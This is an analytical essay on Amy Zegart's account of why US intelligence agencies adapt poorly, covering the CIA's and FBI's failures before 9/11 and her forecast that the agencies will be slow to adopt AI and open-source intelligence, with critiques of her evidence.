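# Amy Zegart on why intelligence agencies fail to adapt, and what that predicts for their use of AI

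## Zegart's explanation of why agencies do not adapt

Amy Zegart is an American political scientist who studies why U.S. intelligence agencies change so slowly. She is a senior fellow at Stanford's Hoover Institution and Freeman Spogli Institute. She worked on the Clinton administration's National Security Council staff in 1993 and advised the 2000 Bush-Cheney presidential campaign, according to America Reads' *What is Amy Zegart reading* (2007).

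Zegart writes about the Intelligence Community (IC), the US government's eighteen intelligence agencies. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) recruits spies abroad and writes analysis for the president. The National Security Agency intercepts communications, the National Reconnaissance Office builds and runs spy satellites, and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) pursues spies and terrorists at home. The armed services and several civilian departments have their own intelligence units. Most of these agencies belong to departments that also have other responsibilities, above all the Department of Defense, and much of her argument depends on this.

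Zegart developed the argument in two books, one on how the agencies were created and a later one, *Spying Blind*, on why they did not adapt to terrorism before September 11, 2001. In a 2022 review, Erik Dahl wrote that *Spying Blind* was still the most comprehensive academic study of the intelligence failures behind the attacks.

### What counts as adaptation

Organization theorists use the word "adaptation" loosely, so Zegart (2007) defines it herself in *Spying Blind*. An organization adapts when it makes a large change, or many small changes that add up to one, and fits the outside world better as a result. A change is large if the organization takes on major new tasks or does its old ones with substantially different structures, processes or beliefs. In her own university department, she counts a new graduate degree program as an adaptation, but new mailing labels as only a change.

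The requirement for a better fit is the hard part, because an agency can reform quickly and still fall behind if the world changes faster. One former official told Zegart that there was no point in going at half the speed of Moore's Law (the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) when the world was going at full speed. She therefore distrusts agency heads who answer criticism with long lists of new initiatives. To avoid judging in hindsight, she calls something an adaptation failure only if she can show that officials knew about the weakness at the time and did not fix it.

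Adopting a technology, which means acquiring it and putting it to use, is a smaller change than adapting. An agency could give every analyst a program that summarizes foreign newspapers, but it would not have adapted in Zegart's sense if the analysts kept writing the same reports and earning promotion in the same way. Robert Mueller, who ran the FBI after 2001, encountered this difference during his years of struggling to replace its paper files. He said in early 2007 that he would love to have a contractor come in and fix the computers, but that the bureau also had to change business practices it had probably kept for ninety-eight years.

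### Agencies that their rivals helped design

Zegart's first explanation was that some agencies were flawed from the start. *Flawed by Design* (1999) examines the creation in the late 1940s of the CIA, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the committee of armed service heads) and the National Security Council (the president's forum for foreign and defense policy). She found that most of the people involved gave little thought to broad national concerns. President Truman wanted a foreign policy system that worked. Officials in the existing departments had the expertise, staying power and motive to sabotage new competitors, and members of Congress had little incentive to stop them.

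The CIA is the clearest case. Its backers wanted one agency to pull together intelligence from across the government. The FBI and the military intelligence units did not want to be overseen, and the departments of State, Justice, War and Navy worked together to strip the proposed agency of its coordinating powers. *Spying Blind* describes the concessions they had won by the time Truman signed the National Security Act on July 26, 1947. The director of central intelligence was given two jobs, running the CIA and coordinating other agencies' intelligence work, but had strong authority over money and staff only in the first. The CIA was placed under the National Security Council, whose members included the heads of the organizations it was supposed to coordinate. Existing agencies kept an explicit right to collect and distribute their own intelligence. The act also barred the CIA from police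 work and internal security at home, partly because people feared an American Gestapo and partly because the FBI lobbied hard to protect its jurisdiction.

The arrangement became entrenched, and by 1992 the intelligence community had thirteen major agencies, eight of them inside the Defense Department. The director of central intelligence controlled less than 20 percent of the total budget and could not move money between agencies without their approval. Attempts to strengthen central control kept failing. CSIS, a Washington research institute, traces the idea of a centralized intelligence director to 1955 and names prominent advocates who failed to get it adopted, including Clark Clifford in 1976 and Stansfield Turner in 1985.

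In the book's account, an agency that starts weak can still recover. The National Security Council did so after several presidents found loopholes in the 1947 act and used them to reinvent its staff. The Joint Chiefs, however, remained stuck with their original design for nearly forty years, and in Zegart's judgment the CIA's analysis branch never recovered from its origins.

A single case rarely shows how much of an outcome is due to the design of agencies and how much to a leader's own judgment. Romesh Ratnesar, reviewing *Flawed by Design* in 1999, used the book to argue that President Clinton came late to the idea of sending ground troops to Kosovo that spring because his advice came from bureaucracies that each followed their own interest. But Ratnesar admitted that Clinton's own uncertainty about how to fight a war might account for much of the delay.

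### Why one discipline was not enough

Zegart turned to organization theory to explain why people inside an agency carry on as before even when a new threat is obvious, since the agency's flawed origins do not explain this. In that field, sociologists, economists and business scholars mostly study private firms. They had shown that employees grow attached to habits, routines and identities, and that even firms adapt badly, but they had mostly left out politics. Employees' habits cannot explain why presidents and legislators, who do not share them, also failed to overhaul the agencies.

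Political scientists had the opposite blind spot, because they seldom looked inside the agencies. Many of them explain what officials do by the incentives of the offices they hold, and they are good at showing how individually sensible choices add up to a bad result. Each intelligence agency has good reason to guard its own budget, for example, but the system as a whole suffers for it. Their main debate was over whether Congress, the president, or the bureaucrats themselves control the bureaucracy. All sides assumed that agencies can change direction when someone makes them, but Zegart thought the greater danger was that they could not.

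Population ecology, a branch of organization theory that dates from the 1970s, looks most useful here. Its proponents hold that individual firms rarely adapt, and that industries improve because old firms fail and better-suited ones replace them, much as natural selection changes a species without changing any one animal. American business has the turnover this process requires. Of the 5.5 million firms that the Census Bureau tracked in 1990, 31 percent were out of business four years later.

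Zegart argues that government does not weed out agencies that perform poorly, because interest groups and elected officials protect agencies in which they have a stake. She relies on a pilot study by Herbert Kaufman, who found that 148 of 175 government organizations that existed in 1923, or 85 percent, still existed fifty years later. Other units took over the work of the remaining 27. If she is right, the public sector will fill up with poor performers that no newcomer threatens, and it can improve only if existing agencies change themselves.

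The 85 percent figure is disputed. David Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, studied the years 1946 to 1997 and found that 62 percent of the agencies created in that period had come to an end. Zegart acknowledges this evidence in her endnotes. Libgober (2020) attributes much of the disagreement to how agency death is defined. When an agency no longer exists in law but its old staff do the same work under a new name, Lewis's approach tends to count it as dead, while Kaufman's tends not to. An example in the IC is the Defense Mapping Agency, which merged with other imagery offices in 1996 to form what is now the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency.

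The looser definition seems to suit Zegart's purposes better, since staff keep their habits and loyalties when they move. Lewis's work even supports her in one respect. He found that political turnover was a primary cause of termination, with agencies in danger when their opponents gain power. Natural selection would require agencies to be terminated for poor performance, and termination by political opponents is a poor substitute. Those opponents also don't always succeed. In 2025 officials of Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) tried to close several small agencies, including AmeriCorps, where they put nearly all the staff on leave. *DOGE's Final Failure* told the story a year later in the newsletter Wake Up To Politics.

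### Three routes to reform and what blocks them

Zegart builds her general model from the position of an agency head who sees the world changing and wants the agency to keep up. An agency can reform itself through memos, new guidelines or penalties for unwanted behavior. Reform can also come from elsewhere in the executive branch, through a presidential order or directive, or from a statute, which requires both Congress and the president.

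Zegart gives three reasons why the nature of organizations keeps agencies from reforming themselves. One is bounded rationality, the limits on what leaders can know and consider. They face an uncertain future with partial information and little time, so they settle for whatever looks good enough. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the CIA's leaders spent the early 1990s cutting costs without much thought about emerging threats, and the FBI's leaders stuck to crime fighting.

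Another reason agencies do not adapt is structural secrecy. Organizations divide work among specialists for efficiency, but the specialists then lose track of what the others are doing, and senior managers cannot see what is working. Standard reports and automated systems, the usual remedy, make this worse because an idea that does not fit the form never reaches senior managers.

She calls her remaining reason the liability of time. Managers write procedures and train people to follow them, which makes an organization reliable but also locks in methods that later stop making sense. The US Army, for example, kept a horse cavalry until World War II, and until the mid-1990s, customs forms for ships entering American ports included a question about how many cannons were on board. Colleagues who work together for years also come to think alike and resent deviation.

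Firms face all of these problems too, but Zegart thinks they are worse for agencies. A firm's managers know that it can go out of business, and its founders and staff want it to succeed, whereas an agency's opponents may have helped design it, as the CIA's did. Business executives can also hire, fire and raise money more freely than public managers. One intelligence official described the intelligence community to her as "the Commerce Department with secrets", where every manager spent half their time on the three percent of people who should not have been there.

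Rational self-interest keeps the executive branch from reforming the agencies. Presidents want agencies that work, since voters hold them responsible for nearly everything. But they have little time and few formal powers, and changing the CIA's personnel system doesn't win elections. By Zegart's account, no president attempted major intelligence reform between 1947 and September 2001. Officials in the national security agencies have strong reasons to resist reform, because their agencies' work overlaps. Officials at the Environmental Protection Agency can ignore how the Social Security Administration runs, but in foreign policy one agency usually gains authority at another's expense.

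The fragmented structure of the federal government makes reform by statute difficult. A bill has to win several majorities in both houses and get past committees whose chairmen may lose jurisdiction if it passes. Opponents who cannot defeat it can usually weaken it. The worst weaknesses, such as the split authority of 1947, generally need legislation, which is the hardest route to reform. Self-interest is also an obstacle in Congress, because legislators gain nothing with voters from intelligence reform and a scattered set of agencies gives more committees something to oversee.

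Paul Pillar, a 28-year veteran of the intelligence agencies, offers a counterexample to Zegart's claim that reform does not generally arise from within. In 1986 the CIA set up a Counterterrorist Center that brought together officers from different directorates and agencies. Pillar (2021), in *Intelligence reorganization in the wake of 9/11 didn't make us any safer*, says that this broke a good deal of "bureaucratic crockery" and disproved the idea that such reforms need outside pressure. He was later the center's deputy chief, so he knows the case well and has some stake in it. Zegart's claim allows for exceptions, and one new center falls short of her standard for a whole agency. Still, it was a real change in structure, and her model does not explain why it happened when it did.

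A deeper objection is to her view of what adaptation looks like. In *How Intelligent Is Intelligence Reform?* (2006), an exchange with Zegart in *International Security*, Joshua Rovner and Austin Long called her model "theoretically compelling" but argued that she had assumed, without justification, that a new threat requires reorganization, and that she preferred centralization whatever the threat. The American Interest's *Intelligence as a Service Industry* (2012) defends having many agencies because the IC serves very different customers, and merging agencies would simplify the organization chart but might not serve those customers better. The objection has some force because Zegart defines adaptation as a better fit with the outside world, and a more centralized IC is only one guess at what would fit better.

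### How any reform succeeds

Barriers that never change cannot explain why reform comes in one year and not another. Zegart argues that large changes usually need a shock from outside, and that even a shock may not be enough. The attacks of September 2001 led to a Department of Homeland Security, but an overhaul of the IC had to wait until the summer of 2004, when several things happened at once. George Tenet, the director of central intelligence and the agencies' most prominent defender, resigned. A Senate report on the faulty intelligence about Iraq's weapons came out during an election campaign, which gave legislators a reason to care. And the 9/11 Commission and the victims' families began to lobby, becoming the first interest groups for intelligence reform.

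Zegart writes that together these events "temporarily suspended" the barriers. In December 2004 Congress created a director of national intelligence and a National Counterterrorism Center. The Pentagon and its congressional allies still weakened the new director's powers over budgets and personnel. Zegart grants that many people consider the counterterrorism center one of the period's best improvements, but adds that its analysts each needed more than half a dozen computers to reach all of their networks.

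The model explains which reforms succeed better than it explains when they succeed. Two successful reforms avoided the barriers it describes. Presidents could rebuild the National Security Council staff because they had found a way to do so under existing law. In 2003, President George W. Bush used his own authority to set up a center for analyzing terrorist threats, to the disadvantage of the Department of Homeland Security, which was too new to resist.

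The theory is hard to disprove, because failed reforms support it, and so do successful ones if a critic can call them diluted. The choice of cases also makes the theory harder to test. Zegart writes in her acknowledgments that she first meant to compare how well different foreign policy agencies had responded to the end of the Cold War, but got stuck because officials and experts told her that none had done particularly well. *Spying Blind* therefore has no successful agency to compare with the CIA and the FBI, which makes it hard to tell which of the barriers matters most, or whether an agency could face all of them and still adapt.

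Zegart's view has also changed. In 2007 she wrote that the IC's worst deficiencies remained and that adaptation was "not impossible, but it is close". In *American Spies Are Fighting the Last War, Again*, a 2021 essay on the Hoover Institution's site, she described the reforms after 2001 as the largest restructuring of American intelligence since 1947 and credited the agencies with "stunning counterterrorism successes". Richard Immerman, a historian and former intelligence official, wrote in his introduction to *The Future of Intelligence* (2023) that she was not pessimistic about the IC's prospects of adapting to new technology. These later views are hard to reconcile with permanent barriers to adaptation, unless the barriers only limit how fast and how fully agencies change.

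## The evidence from before 9/11

Under her definition of adaptation failure, Zegart has to show that officials knew about their agencies' weaknesses before the attacks and did not fix them. She tallied what happened to a decade of reform recommendations and reconstructed how the CIA and the FBI handled their leads to the plot. She first made the case in *September 11 and the Adaptation Failure of U.S. Intelligence Agencies* (2005), an article in *International Security*. *Spying Blind* expanded it with interviews of seventy-five current and former officials, all but five anonymous.

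### What became of the advice

Between 1991 and 2001, six commissions, three think tanks and three government bodies published unclassified studies of intelligence, counterterrorism or federal law enforcement. Zegart found 559 recommendations in these twelve reports. She dropped 20 that called for no definite action or dealt only with saving money, and 25 more whose outcome she could not establish from three sources. That left 514, of which 340 were about intelligence.

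Zegart had at least two people who had worked on the studies or in the affected agencies rate progress on each recommendation, because she expected insiders to exaggerate it, if anything. When they disagreed, she recorded the more favorable answer. Even so, by her count the government had fully carried out only 35 of the 340 recommendations (10 percent) before the attacks, and several of those were only for more study. It had carried out 30 in part and 7 to an unknown extent, and had taken no action on the other 268.

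About 84 percent of the 340 recommendations dealt with four problems: staff skills and information sharing, coordination between agencies, priority setting, and recruitment of human sources. The 9/11 Commission and Congress's joint inquiry found the same four problems after the attacks, and Zegart takes this as a sign that the advice was right. But the agreement may be weaker evidence than it seems, because investigators in Washington nearly always find some of these problems. Pillar says that poor communication between departments is a favorite complaint in Washington recriminations on all kinds of subjects.

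Zegart admits that the count has limits. Governments sometimes appoint commissions to deflect blame, some reports propose ideal reforms that nobody expects to pass, and some of the advice now looks shortsighted. The count also gives a proposal to restructure the whole IC the same weight as a proposal for another review. Two documents, a House committee's staff study and the FBI's own strategic plan, supply 128 of the 340 recommendations. Nine reports recommended more aggressive use of human sources and one recommended less, so no government could have adopted every recommendation. Without a similar count for other agencies, such as those for health or transport, it is hard to know whether 10 percent is unusually low.

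Zegart does not need a very precise count to show that people who could have acted had heard about the main weaknesses, repeatedly and in detail, years before the attacks.

### Declared and actual priorities

Zegart has plenty of evidence that officials saw the terrorist threat coming, so ignorance of it is an unlikely explanation for the agencies' failure to adapt. From 1994 on, the director of central intelligence named terrorism as a significant danger in every annual threat assessment he gave Congress, and in February 2001 George Tenet ranked it first. In December 1998 Tenet had told his staff in a memo that they were at war with Osama bin Laden. President Clinton mentioned terrorism in every State of the Union address from 1994, and in 1999 his defense secretary predicted in the *Washington Post* that terrorists would attack on American soil.

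The 9/11 Commission was more guarded, as Zegart acknowledges in an endnote. Officials knew that al Qaeda was the enemy and what it wanted, but the Commission doubted that either the Clinton or the Bush administration fully understood how many people it might kill, or how soon.

The agencies did respond. Direct spending on counterterrorism roughly quintupled in the 1990s, and cooperation with foreign services helped break up terrorist cells in about twenty countries after 1997. Tenet and Louis Freeh, the FBI's director from 1993 to 2001, both listed such achievements for investigators, but Zegart distrusts lists of this kind. She looks instead at what an agency does with its staff, money, training and promotions after it declares a priority, a test that works for any agency and any priority.

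The FBI adapted poorly. In May 1998, its strategic plan made terrorism one of its top priorities. Three years later, 1,300 of its 21,000 employees, or 6 percent, were field agents working on terrorism. (The Wilson Center's *Book Launch--Spying Blind*, a summary of a talk by Zegart, gives this as 6 percent of agents, which makes the neglect look worse than it was.) The number of agents on international terrorism cases fell after the plan came out. Counterterrorism spending stayed flat, so most of the tripling that Freeh claimed for his years as director must have come before terrorism became a top priority.

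Training and promotion hardly changed either. New FBI agents spent 28 of their 680 training hours on counterterrorism and counterintelligence combined, and for years the bureau's rules barred analysts from senior posts. Zegart also read the citations for the Presidential Rank Awards, the highest honor in the federal civil service. From 1997 to 2001, 55 percent of the awards to FBI officials were for criminal work and 18 percent were for counterterrorism or counterintelligence. Only two of the nine counterterrorism and counterintelligence winners won purely for preventive work.

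The 6 percent figure proves little by itself, because nobody knows what the right share of staff would have been. The fall in the number of agents after the declaration is better evidence, since a bureau that meant what it said would hardly have let that happen.

The test's result also depends on which declaration one picks. Clinton's 1995 directive on intelligence priorities put transnational terrorism in the third tier, below support for military operations. In the spring of 2001 the Justice Department, which includes the FBI, ranked gun crime, drug trafficking and civil rights above terrorism in its budget plans. A field office that kept chasing drug traffickers was ignoring the FBI's plan but following the department's budget priorities.

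### Two hijackers who used their own names

Zegart's main example begins in January 2000, when CIA officers watched al Qaeda members meet in Kuala Lumpur, Malaysia. The officers learned the full name and passport number of one of them, Khalid al-Mihdhar, and that he had a visa allowing him to enter the United States more than once. On January 8 he flew to Bangkok with Nawaf al-Hazmi and a man called Khallad. The CIA sent Bangkok urgent requests for help, but the three men had disappeared by the time the requests arrived.

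Zegart blames the CIA's structure for this. Its field offices covered territories rather than people, so the Kuala Lumpur office watched the men in Malaysia, the Bangkok office took over once it knew they were in Thailand, and nobody was responsible for the handover. The head of the CIA's bin Laden unit was still telling his superiors that the men were under surveillance in Kuala Lumpur five days after they had vanished.

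If the CIA had asked other agencies, it could have learned al-Hazmi's full name from the National Security Agency's database and found from State Department records that he, too, had a visa. Zegart blames culture for the failure to ask, since CIA officers were used to working from their own agency's information. She says they didn't resume the search because of their incentives. Officers earned credit for dealing with the day's business, and the director of the Counterterrorist Center later explained that a long-term operation like this one was not "heavy water".

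Al-Mihdhar and al-Hazmi flew on to the United States within days and settled in California. The CIA had three chances to put them on the State Department's watch list, which could have kept them out of the country or prompted a search for them. In January 2000 it knew about al-Mihdhar's visa. In March it learned that al-Hazmi had already entered the country. In January 2001 it identified Khallad, to whom both men were linked, as a key figure in the deadly bombing of the American warship USS *Cole* three months earlier.

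Zegart attributes these failures mainly to culture. Keeping terrorists out of the country had never been part of the CIA's job during the Cold War, the agency had no formal training in it, and one employee told investigators that it was "not incumbent" even on the bin Laden unit. One of her endnotes cites a memo with general guidance on watch-listing from December 1999, a month before the Malaysia meeting, so written instructions existed but made no difference.

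In May 2001 a CIA official on assignment to the FBI's international terrorism section reviewed old cables and found the visa, al-Hazmi's journey and Khallad's presence in Malaysia. He concluded that "something bad was definitely up" but did not tell his FBI colleagues. On June 11 a CIA analyst showed photographs of al-Mihdhar to New York FBI agents who were investigating the *Cole* bombing, but would not explain why the CIA had been watching him. Zegart finds all three weaknesses here. CIA officers valued keeping secrets, nobody's career suffered from sharing too little, and junior staff wrongly believed that only their superiors could release information.

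The two men finally went on the watch list on August 23, 2001, after two FBI analysts and a CIA analyst reviewed the files on their own initiative. The FBI now had nineteen days to find them, and Zegart again divides the blame three ways:

- **Structure:** The search went to one field office, New York. Nobody asked the San Diego office, although the men had lived there under their real names and knew one of its informants.
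- **Culture:** The analyst who requested the search thought it was urgent but marked it "routine", because FBI staff ranked intelligence investigations below criminal ones. She, her supervisor and an FBI legal expert also misunderstood the rules on information sharing, and believed they could not open a full criminal investigation.
- **Incentives:** Convictions made careers at the FBI, so intelligence work was unpopular. The search went to an agent who had just finished his first year and had never led an intelligence investigation.

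On the night of September 11, one of the New York agents from whom the CIA had withheld information asked the FBI's technology center to search public records for al-Mihdhar, and within hours he had the correct San Diego address.

The story is good evidence that the failures were not just individual lapses, since different people in two agencies made similar mistakes for twenty months. It is less useful for telling the three weaknesses apart, because Zegart can usually find more than one of them at each step. In her 2005 article, which opens with the same story, she listed "routines, structures, and cultures", but in the book she replaced routines with incentives. The missing watch-list entries would fit under routines at least as well as under culture.

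The case is strongest against people who blame individual leaders. Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism coordinator under Clinton and Bush, argued that daily meetings of senior officials had helped stop attacks around the millennium, and that similar meetings in the summer of 2001 would have brought out what the FBI knew. But the CIA lost track of the men in Bangkok during the millennium alert, while Tenet, Freeh and the national security advisor were getting regular updates on the operation. The most famous success of the period owed little to the White House. Diana Dean, a customs inspector in Washington State, stopped a nervous driver who was carrying explosives for an attack on Los Angeles airport. She later said that nobody had told her to watch for terrorists.

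### Twenty-three missed opportunities

Zegart counts eleven missed opportunities at the CIA and twelve at the FBI, and ten of the twenty-three concern al-Mihdhar and al-Hazmi. Most of the rest come from the summer of 2001. In July Kenneth Williams, an FBI agent in Phoenix, warned headquarters that bin Laden might be sending people to American flight schools, but hardly anyone read his memo. That same month, the FBI's acting director discussed the terrorist threat with all fifty-six field offices and asked them to have evidence teams ready for after an attack. In August agents in Minneapolis arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, a suspicious flight student who later pleaded guilty to conspiracy in the plot, but they could not get a warrant to search his belongings.

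The number twenty-three is only a rough guide, because seven of the twenty-three come from just two events. Williams's memo accounts for three of the FBI's twelve, and Moussaoui's arrest accounts for three more and for one of the CIA's eleven.

Zegart gives three reasons to reject the familiar objection that the CIA's missed opportunities look obvious only in hindsight. Roberta Wohlstetter made the classic version of that argument in her 1962 study of Pearl Harbor, where American intelligence had pieces of information about the attack but could not pick them out from the noise. Before 9/11, CIA officers had already picked out the men in Malaysia as important, so in Zegart's words the signal was "found and then lost". By the summer of 2001, officials were also expecting a major al Qaeda attack, which narrowed what they had to look for. Finally, the CIA missed all eleven of its opportunities,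 which suggests to Zegart that something fundamental was broken.

Her first answer is convincing for al-Mihdhar and al-Hazmi, but less so for the FBI's general failure to look for leads in July. Her last answer is weak, because anyone who works backwards from a successful attack will find a roughly perfect record of failure. If the CIA had taken one of its opportunities and stopped the plot, the attack would not have happened and nobody would have compiled the list.

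### Was it an intelligence failure?

Rovner and Long dispute that September 11 was a failure of the intelligence agencies. They argue that the intelligence community gave accurate strategic warning of the terrorist threat and good tactical warning of the coming attacks, and that what followed was a "national failure".

The claim about strategic warning is hard to deny, and Zegart's own evidence that officials saw the threat supports it. Tactical warning is more open to dispute, and *Spying Blind*, published the year after their exchange, contains much evidence on it. Most of the threat reports in the summer of 2001 pointed to targets overseas. The CIA's daily brief for the president carried forty items on bin Laden and al Qaeda that year, and none assessed the scale of the threat to the United States.

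It is difficult to call the best-known item, "Bin Ladin Determined to Strike in U.S." from August 6, good tactical warning. Zegart counted the words and found that 82 percent of it dealt with the years 1993 to 1999. It told the president that the FBI had about seventy investigations related to bin Laden, a number that officials later admitted was exaggerated. It did not mention that al-Hazmi had entered the country or that al-Mihdhar had a visa.

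Pillar takes a position between the two. He calls the work on bin Laden a strategic success and September 11 a tactical failure. Some failures of this kind are inevitable, he says, because a terrorist group's inner planning is among the hardest things to penetrate. He also denies that the agencies lacked ways to talk to each other. When he was deputy chief of the Counterterrorist Center in the 1990s, a senior FBI agent served as a second deputy in the office next to his. He says the trouble was that people had overfull in-boxes and were too slow to empty them.

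Zegart's case study partly answers Pillar. The CIA didn't need a source inside the plot to learn al-Mihdhar's name or find his visa, because it already had both. Overwork may well explain why officers dropped the search after Bangkok, and CIA officials told investigators as much. But it doesn't explain why an official who found time to read the old cables in May 2001, and saw the danger, said nothing to the FBI colleagues he was working with. Pillar is right that channels existed, and this should worry anyone who wants to fix the problem by reorganizing. The usual remedy is to post one agency's staff to another, and this official was already on such a posting.

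Richard Betts, a political scientist at Columbia, wrote soon after the attacks that "even the best intelligence systems will have big failures". Zegart replies that the American agencies were nowhere near the best and could have done better. Her count of neglected advice supports the claim that they could have done better. To show that they were nowhere near the best, she would need to compare them with other countries' services, and the only comparison she reports comes from a former official who told her that other countries' organizations were "more feckless than we are". Betts's point still holds either way, because even a well-run service will sometimes fail, so one disaster isn't enough to judge whether a service is well run.

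Zegart and Pillar both disagree with the 9/11 Commission's emphasis, noted by Dahl, on a wider failure of imagination in government and society. Pillar objects that terrorists had already tried to use hijacked aircraft as weapons. Zegart describes a plan to crash a plane into CIA headquarters, which police in Manila discovered in 1995.

### What one disaster can show about causes

Zegart chose a case whose outcome she already knew and had no successful agency to compare it with. Political scientists call this selecting on the dependent variable. If a researcher looks only at failures, any feature that all agencies share will appear in every case, whether or not it causes failure.

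A study of this kind can still rule out explanations, and Zegart does this well with ignorance of the threat and fairly well with inattentive leaders. It can also trace events closely enough to show how a weakness produced a particular mistake. For example, a CIA officer said that watch-listing was not his job, and the agency had no training in it, so the link between the organization and the error is reasonably clear.

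The al-Mihdhar case can't show how often agencies with these weaknesses fail, or how much each weakness matters. It also can't show that better agencies would have stopped the attacks, and Zegart says that no one will ever know. Showing that weak organization led to missed leads also doesn't explain why the weakness lasted through the 1990s. Her three barriers are meant to explain that, but the case offers little evidence about them.

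Zegart could have made more use of the differences in how well the agencies performed. In 1993 the FBI foiled a plot to blow up New York landmarks, despite having much the same structure, culture and incentives that she blames for its failures in 2001. Clarke told investigators that the New York field office understood al Qaeda while the others he visited were "clueless", although they all had the same headquarters and promotion rules. She could have compared New York with those other offices, or the CIA's success in helping to break up terrorist cells with its failure to track the men it lost in Bangkok. These comparisons might have shown which weaknesses caused the failures.

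## The forecast for AI and open-source intelligence

Zegart turned from terrorism to technology in *Spies, Lies, and Algorithms* (2022). She had first planned a textbook, because her UCLA students had learned most of what they knew about intelligence from spy-themed entertainment. She finished about a decade later than planned, and by then her subject had changed. In *A View from the CT Foxhole*, an interview with the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point shortly before publication, she said that cyber threats, Edward Snowden's leaks and other changes had convinced her that the agencies faced another "adapt-or-fail moment", like the one on 9/11.

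Zegart predicts that the agencies will be too slow to adopt AI and open-source intelligence (OSINT), which analysts produce from information that anyone can lawfully obtain, such as news, social media and commercial satellite images. AI is useful for OSINT because there is far more open information than people can review unaided.

### The argument in steps

Zegart made the argument in the book and in a 2021 essay for the Hoover Institution. She put much of it to the House Intelligence Committee in February 2023, in her *Opening Statement for the Record* (2023), and developed it later that year in a chapter on intelligence budgets, *I Spy a Problem* (2023). Reduced to its steps, it runs:

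1. Government agencies rarely die when they perform badly, so they keep structures, cultures and incentives that suited an earlier threat.
2. In the 1990s officials saw that the threat had changed, and the CIA and the FBI still failed to adapt.
3. After 2001 the agencies changed a great deal, but they fitted themselves to fighting terrorism.
4. New technology is now changing both the threats and the work of intelligence, at great speed.
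5. The agencies still favor secret information, lifelong staff and technology from inside government.
6. Neither more money nor leaders who see the problem will be enough to change this.
7. So without far-reaching reform, the agencies will fall behind.

Zegart's work on 9/11 supports the claims about the 1990s. On the years after 2001, she told The Hub that a senior official's biggest worry right after the attacks was that by the time the agencies had mastered al-Qaeda, it might no longer be the problem. She thinks that is what happened. But if so, the agencies did master it, even though they were as protected from going out of business as they had been in the 1990s. The forecast therefore needs separate evidence that the old weaknesses persist with technology. It also has no date or measure, so it is hard to say how slow the agencies would have to be to prove her right.

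### The five mores

Zegart says technology brings intelligence agencies "five mores": more threats, speed, data, customers and competitors. She describes AI as a threat, a tool for analysts and a help to the agencies' competitors.

Threats to the United States have multiplied because hackers can attack across the oceans that used to protect it, as Russia did when it interfered in the 2016 election. AI also makes deception easier. During the war in Ukraine, impostors used AI-generated video of Michael McFaul, a former US ambassador to Russia, to trick Ukrainian officials.

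Zegart illustrates speed with the time presidents have to consider intelligence. John F. Kennedy had thirteen days in the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, and George W. Bush had less than thirteen hours on September 11. Today, Zegart says, a president may have thirteen minutes or thirteen seconds. The comparison oversimplifies the history, since Kennedy could keep the discovery of the missiles secret, while Bush was responding to an attack that everyone had seen.

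To show the volume of data, she cites a soldier in the Middle East who, by his own count, received ten thousand classified emails in 120 days in 2020. That is about eighty-three a day, similar to what many office workers receive. Her figure for imagery is more alarming. Zegart told the committee that each sensor in a combat theater was capturing more than three football seasons' worth of high-definition images a day in 2018. She most wants AI as a tool for imagery. An algorithm could search pictures for missile sites, she told CTC, and leave the analyst free to work out what Kim Jong Un intends.

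The new customers include power companies and banks, which need cyberattack warnings that their staff can read without a security clearance. In October 2022 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency published the technical details of twenty software flaws that Chinese government hackers had exploited.

The competitors are outsiders who can now do work that once required a spy agency. In 2021 researchers at a California institute used commercial satellite images to find more than two hundred new missile silos in China. Algorithms help outsiders process images faster. Commercial images also help hostile governments. In 2020 Iran used them to monitor American forces in Iraq before a missile attack that wounded more than a hundred people.

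### Why she expects adoption to be slow

Zegart's main explanation is cultural. People who have spent their careers stealing secrets value secrets more than anything they could read in a newspaper, so OSINT remains a "second-class citizen". Organizational structure makes this worse. No agency has OSINT as its main job, so nobody with a large budget and a say in decisions argues for it.

Her own evidence shows that the agencies' culture can change. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, American agencies declassified intelligence to warn the world, and Zegart told the committee that they were making "significant progress" in serving outsiders. She still called this an unnatural act for organizations used to secrecy. But it happened without a new agency, which is hard to reconcile with her claim in the 2021 essay that "secret agencies will always favor secrets".

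Hiring is another obstacle. Engineers can wait months or years for a security clearance, and the agencies still recruit as if people will stay for life, although many technologists expect to change jobs several times. Zegart says that at Stanford she sees "the ones who got away". Her students can help explain why talented people give up on government, but they can't show how many good engineers the agencies hire elsewhere.

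The agencies also have to buy the kind of technology they once helped to invent. Government agencies created GPS and the internet, but private companies now develop most new technology and sell it worldwide. In *Amy Zegart* (2023), an interview with Stanford's AI institute (HAI), she said that adopting technology from outside takes different skills from inventing it inside. Speed is also a problem. After a meeting between Pentagon officials and investors, she told CTC that "fast" meant a decade in the Pentagon, a year to venture capitalists and a month in Silicon Valley. Her example concerns the military, but half of the eighteen intelligence agencies are in the Defense Department.

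*Open Source A Practitioners Perspective*, an article in the CIA's journal, cites CSIS researchers who also found the IC's culture resistant to new technology and the workflow changes it brings. The researchers added that this is true of all large organizations. If so, culture may explain why the agencies are slow, but not why they would be slower than a large bank or China's intelligence services.

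### Can two periods rule out money?

Zegart infers that intelligence agencies adapt poorly because of how they are organized, since she sees poor adaptation both when budgets fell and when they grew. Intelligence spending fell by about 20 percent in the 1990s, then rose from an estimated $60.37 billion in 2001 to $89.8 billion in 2022, an increase of 49 percent in constant dollars. She says nobody really knows how much money matters, but that it is "probably less than we think".

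The figures are uncertain because the government kept total spending secret in most years before 2007. Zegart took the 2001 figure from an estimate by congressional researchers, and for the surrounding years she assumed equal annual increases. She writes that intelligence budgets "have never been higher", but her chart shows a peak of $103.93 billion in 2010. Adjusted for inflation, spending in 2022 was about 14 percent below that peak.

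Even with better figures, the comparison could show only that agencies can adapt poorly when money isn't short. The shortage may still have done harm in the 1990s, because the same result can have different causes at different times. Zegart herself quotes George Tenet's testimony that the IC lost a quarter of its workforce in that decade, and that the National Security Agency hired no new technologists "during the greatest information technology change in our lifetimes". Both directly affect an agency's ability to adopt technology.

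Her best reply is that even unlimited money probably wouldn't have led the CIA to put the two hijackers on the watch list, since CIA officers did not think this was their job. But adding a name to a list costs almost nothing, whereas AI needs expensive computing power and engineers. In her interview with CTC, Zegart said that the government was not spending "nearly enough" on AI, and compared the sums involved with the price of a single new bomber, half a billion to a billion dollars. She also thought that much of the AI money was going to the wrong companies.

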